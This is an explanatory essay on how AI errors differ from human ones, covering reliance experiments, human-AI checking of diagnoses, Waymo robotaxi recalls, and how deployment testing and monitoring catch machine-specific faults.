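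Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very good. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reply about where to install it doesn't help, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. A reply about baby food brands is just as useless and much stranger. Among participants who saw the stranger kind of error, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

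Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no calculus, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, which it gets right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

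Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks to find out how people generalise from one model answer to another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with which questions eight models answered correctly. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right, the predicted beliefs matched GPT-4's performance best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who want 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379.

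The second result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. These scores imply that people would give each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. People were overconfident about every model, but there is only weak evidence that they were more overconfident about the strongest one.

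People don't always rely less on a tool because its errors are strange, such as failures on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. But they averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

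The pattern of failures in that experiment was fairly easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool that is unlike them as long as they can tell what it does well. People readily use calculators for arithmetic, for example, even though calculators can do little else. It's harder to learn the pattern for a chatbot, which does hundreds of jobs in the same window. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users' impressions of a model from one kind of task carried over to others. Someone who has seen a model write fluently may therefore expect it to get its facts right.

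### What a checker has to do

One advantage of strange errors is that a person checking the model's work is unlikely to make them too. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases and a person is wrong on 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about five cases, and the model's other 45 or so errors will show up as disagreements. If both are wrong on 30 of the same cases, only 20 of the model's errors will show up this way.

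| Errors in common | Model's errors exposed | Person's errors exposed | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | 90 |

A disagreement shows that one answer is wrong, but not which one. With five shared errors, the model is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, or 68%, so a checker has to pick the right answer more than 68% of the time to improve on the model alone. A checker who is right in 80% of disagreements will reduce the total from the model's 50 errors to 33, but one who is right in only 60% will raise it to 61. With 30 shared errors, even a checker who is right in 80% of disagreements will reduce the total just to 48.

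Adding a person to an AI system can make its results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

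Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and 90% with help from an AI that was again 73% accurate. Describing the AI's behaviour to people improved their results in both tasks, though in the review task only after some practice.

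The review covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them can have involved modern language models. It also found that showing people an AI's explanations or confidence, which are both common methods meant to help a checker, made no significant difference on average.

Another approach is to combine the answers by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to decide whom to trust. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written medical cases, 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and lists from five language models of early 2024. Each diagnosis scores 1 if it is first on a list, 1/2 if second, and so on, and scores from more accurate sources count for more. Suppose a physician lists appendicitis and then a stomach infection, while an equally accurate model lists a stomach infection and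 then kidney stones. Appendicitis scores 1, kidney stones score 0.5, and the stomach infection wins with 1.5.

Adding one physician improved the results of every model, and even of all five models combined, which did better than 85% of physicians. The physicians helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two wrong models did, so wrong answers rarely scored highest.

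The errors weren't independent, though. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but noticeably less often in those a model had missed. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper limit for real clinics, partly because the editors of the collection may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones.

As models improve, more of the errors that remain may be ones that people can't catch. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, none of the systems' first diagnoses matched the reference, and in seven of those, neither did the first diagnosis of any physician who answered. A physician would therefore have been little help with these cases, though eight cases are too few to prove much, and some of the reference diagnoses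 might be debatable.

### Answer first, then compare

A person and a model can check each other only if neither simply copies the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites two recent trials that show how easily this independence is lost. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of a sample of 58 cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received wrong advice from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

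Clinicians should therefore write down their own judgement before they see the model's, and keep it out of the model's input. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, but they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer.

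They also want hospitals to count shared errors on their own cases before adopting a model. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times the chance level. They suggest that a hospital might reject any model whose overlap is more than 1.2 times that level.

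That limit seems too strict. In the example, the clinician would still expose 60 of the model's 75 errors, compared with about 68 if the errors were independent. A limit on the ratio is also hard to check. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The number of serious errors that both would miss seems a better basis for the decision, and they also propose a separate limit for those. The counts are worth repeating after an update, because a more accurate model can share more errors with the clinicians than the old one did.

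### One driver in thousands of cars

In a driverless car, nobody compares the machine's answer with a person's before the car acts. Cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a mistake one car makes can recur in the others.

According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, earlier recalls of Waymo's robotaxis addressed low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and problems involving towed vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. People also hit poles and drive into floodwater, but often because they are tired or distracted, which doesn't happen to computers. Recalls describe defects, not crash rates, so they can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

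A 2025 failure shows that a machine can make the same mistake as a human driver for a different reason. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped correctly but then drove on while the bus was still signalling. The software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and as a result a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path.

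People also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo looked at how often they do when considering the recall. But a person who has stopped for a bus knows why they are waiting and would be unlikely to drive on as a courtesy to it. The faulty software was in 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The error was machine-specific in both senses, since it was unlike human mistakes and appeared only with that release, though Waymo didn't report whether the change involved a trained network or ordinary code.

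Copying software also makes errors faster to fix. Waymo installed the correction in all 3,067 vehicles between November 5 and 17, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days.

A repair doesn't always work, however. On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A confusing row of cones might mislead a human driver too, but the seven cars had the same software, so if one made the mistake, the others were likely to make it too.

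By June 29, Waymo had updated every car that could drive itself on freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars later drove into an active closure on Highway 101. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

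### What testing must cover

If developers test a model in 16-bit arithmetic on one type of chip, then give customers a 4-bit version on another, they haven't tested the system customers use. The test should use the same weights, number format, chip, software and prompt template that customers will get, although even then one test can't reveal every source of error.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
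|---|---|---|
| Standard test of the deployed combination | Wrong templates, damage from compression, bugs that affect many answers | Rare faults, and shortcuts that also work on the test data |
| Repeated runs at different loads | Errors from sampling or rounding | Errors that recur every time |
| The same calculation on another chip of the same type | Defective chips | Errors in the weights, and bugs in software that both chips run |
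| Stress tests | Shortcuts, and weaknesses that differ between training runs | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Item-by-item comparison with the previous version | Errors that an update introduces | Errors that both versions make |
| Monitoring in use | Rare faults, worn-out chips, unexpected situations | Plausible errors that nobody notices |

The size of a test limits which errors it can find. If an error affects one request in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, and someone still has to recognise it. A faulty GPU that goes wrong once in millions of calculations will pass almost any test of this kind, so ByteDance's engineers compare calculations between chips while training continues.

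Repeated runs are most useful when the server's load varies, because ten replies from an idle server may all match even if replies from a busy one would differ. If the server uses batch-invariant routines, a mismatch at any load points to a fault.

Developers have to repeat stress tests for each newly trained version, even if only its random seed has changed. As the copies of ResNet-50 showed, a good result for one version is weak evidence that the next will do well.

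Testers need to compare versions item by item, because an almost unchanged score can hide hundreds of new errors, as it did when Clef was compressed. They should first compare two runs of the old version, since rounding or sampling alone will change some answers. This comparison between versions is meant to catch errors like the school bus failure, which the older software didn't have. But it could have caught that failure only if the test included a car that waited behind or beside a bus long enough to calculate that it was in the way.

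Monitoring found the first known school bus incident on September 22, about a week after Waymo had widely deployed the release. In October, engineers investigated why such incidents had become more common and traced the cause, and Waymo began releasing the correction on November 5. Monitoring can catch errors that every earlier test missed, but only after the system has made them in front of real people. The errors also have to stand out. Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted for weeks partly because its evaluations were too noisy to show them, and customers may never complain about a wrong but plausible total on a bill.

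### More human errors, or better checks?

Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. One is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising them more for mistakes that people find hard to understand. The other is to develop new ways to catch the mistakes that machines make.

The case for human-like mistakes is that society already has good defences against them. Hospital staff count instruments after surgery, and accountants record each transaction twice. Users could also predict a more human-like model's failures from experience, and would be less likely to trust it with a job it isn't suited to. Some evidence suggests that models can be trained to be more human-like without losing accuracy. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained image networks to match human judgements of similarity, the networks became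 more accurate.

It matters whether training removes the strange errors or replaces them with errors that people also make. In the 1,000-case example, if training removes 25 of the 45 errors that only the model makes, the model is better and a person can still expose the other 20. If training replaces those 25 with errors that the person also makes, the model is still wrong 50 times, but disagreement with the person exposes only 20 of its errors instead of 45. Mistakes that look reasonable would also be harder to catch by reading the model's replies.

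Users mainly need errors to be predictable, and a machine can be predictable without resembling a person, as a calculator is. Dreyfuss and Raux's black-box experiment even suggests that a less human appearance helps people learn what a system can do. When a person has time to check the answer, making a model's limits clear therefore seems better than making its errors more like human ones.

The argument is different on a road, where other drivers can't compare answers with a robotaxi and have only a second or two to guess what it will do. They are probably safer near a car that makes the mistakes they expect, such as braking late, than near one that stops for a school bus and then sets off again.

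The checks that Schneier and Sanders suggest have limits as well. One is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the replies, which is practical with a machine but would annoy a person. Combining replies reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which is why averaging helped Fortuna and Bertalanič's small models so little. Schneier and Sanders also suggest making models double-check their own work, but warn that a model can produce a plausible explanation for an absurd answer.

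A check works better if it draws on something the model didn't produce, such as a blind second diagnosis or a calculation by an ordinary program. Waymo's June repair included a check of this kind. Besides changing the driving software, the company improved how it identified planned construction zones in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Its cars still drove into a closed lane on Highway 101. Schneier and Sanders recommend confining decision-making AI systems to jobs that suit their actual abilities, and California did much the same when it took the cars off its freeways.
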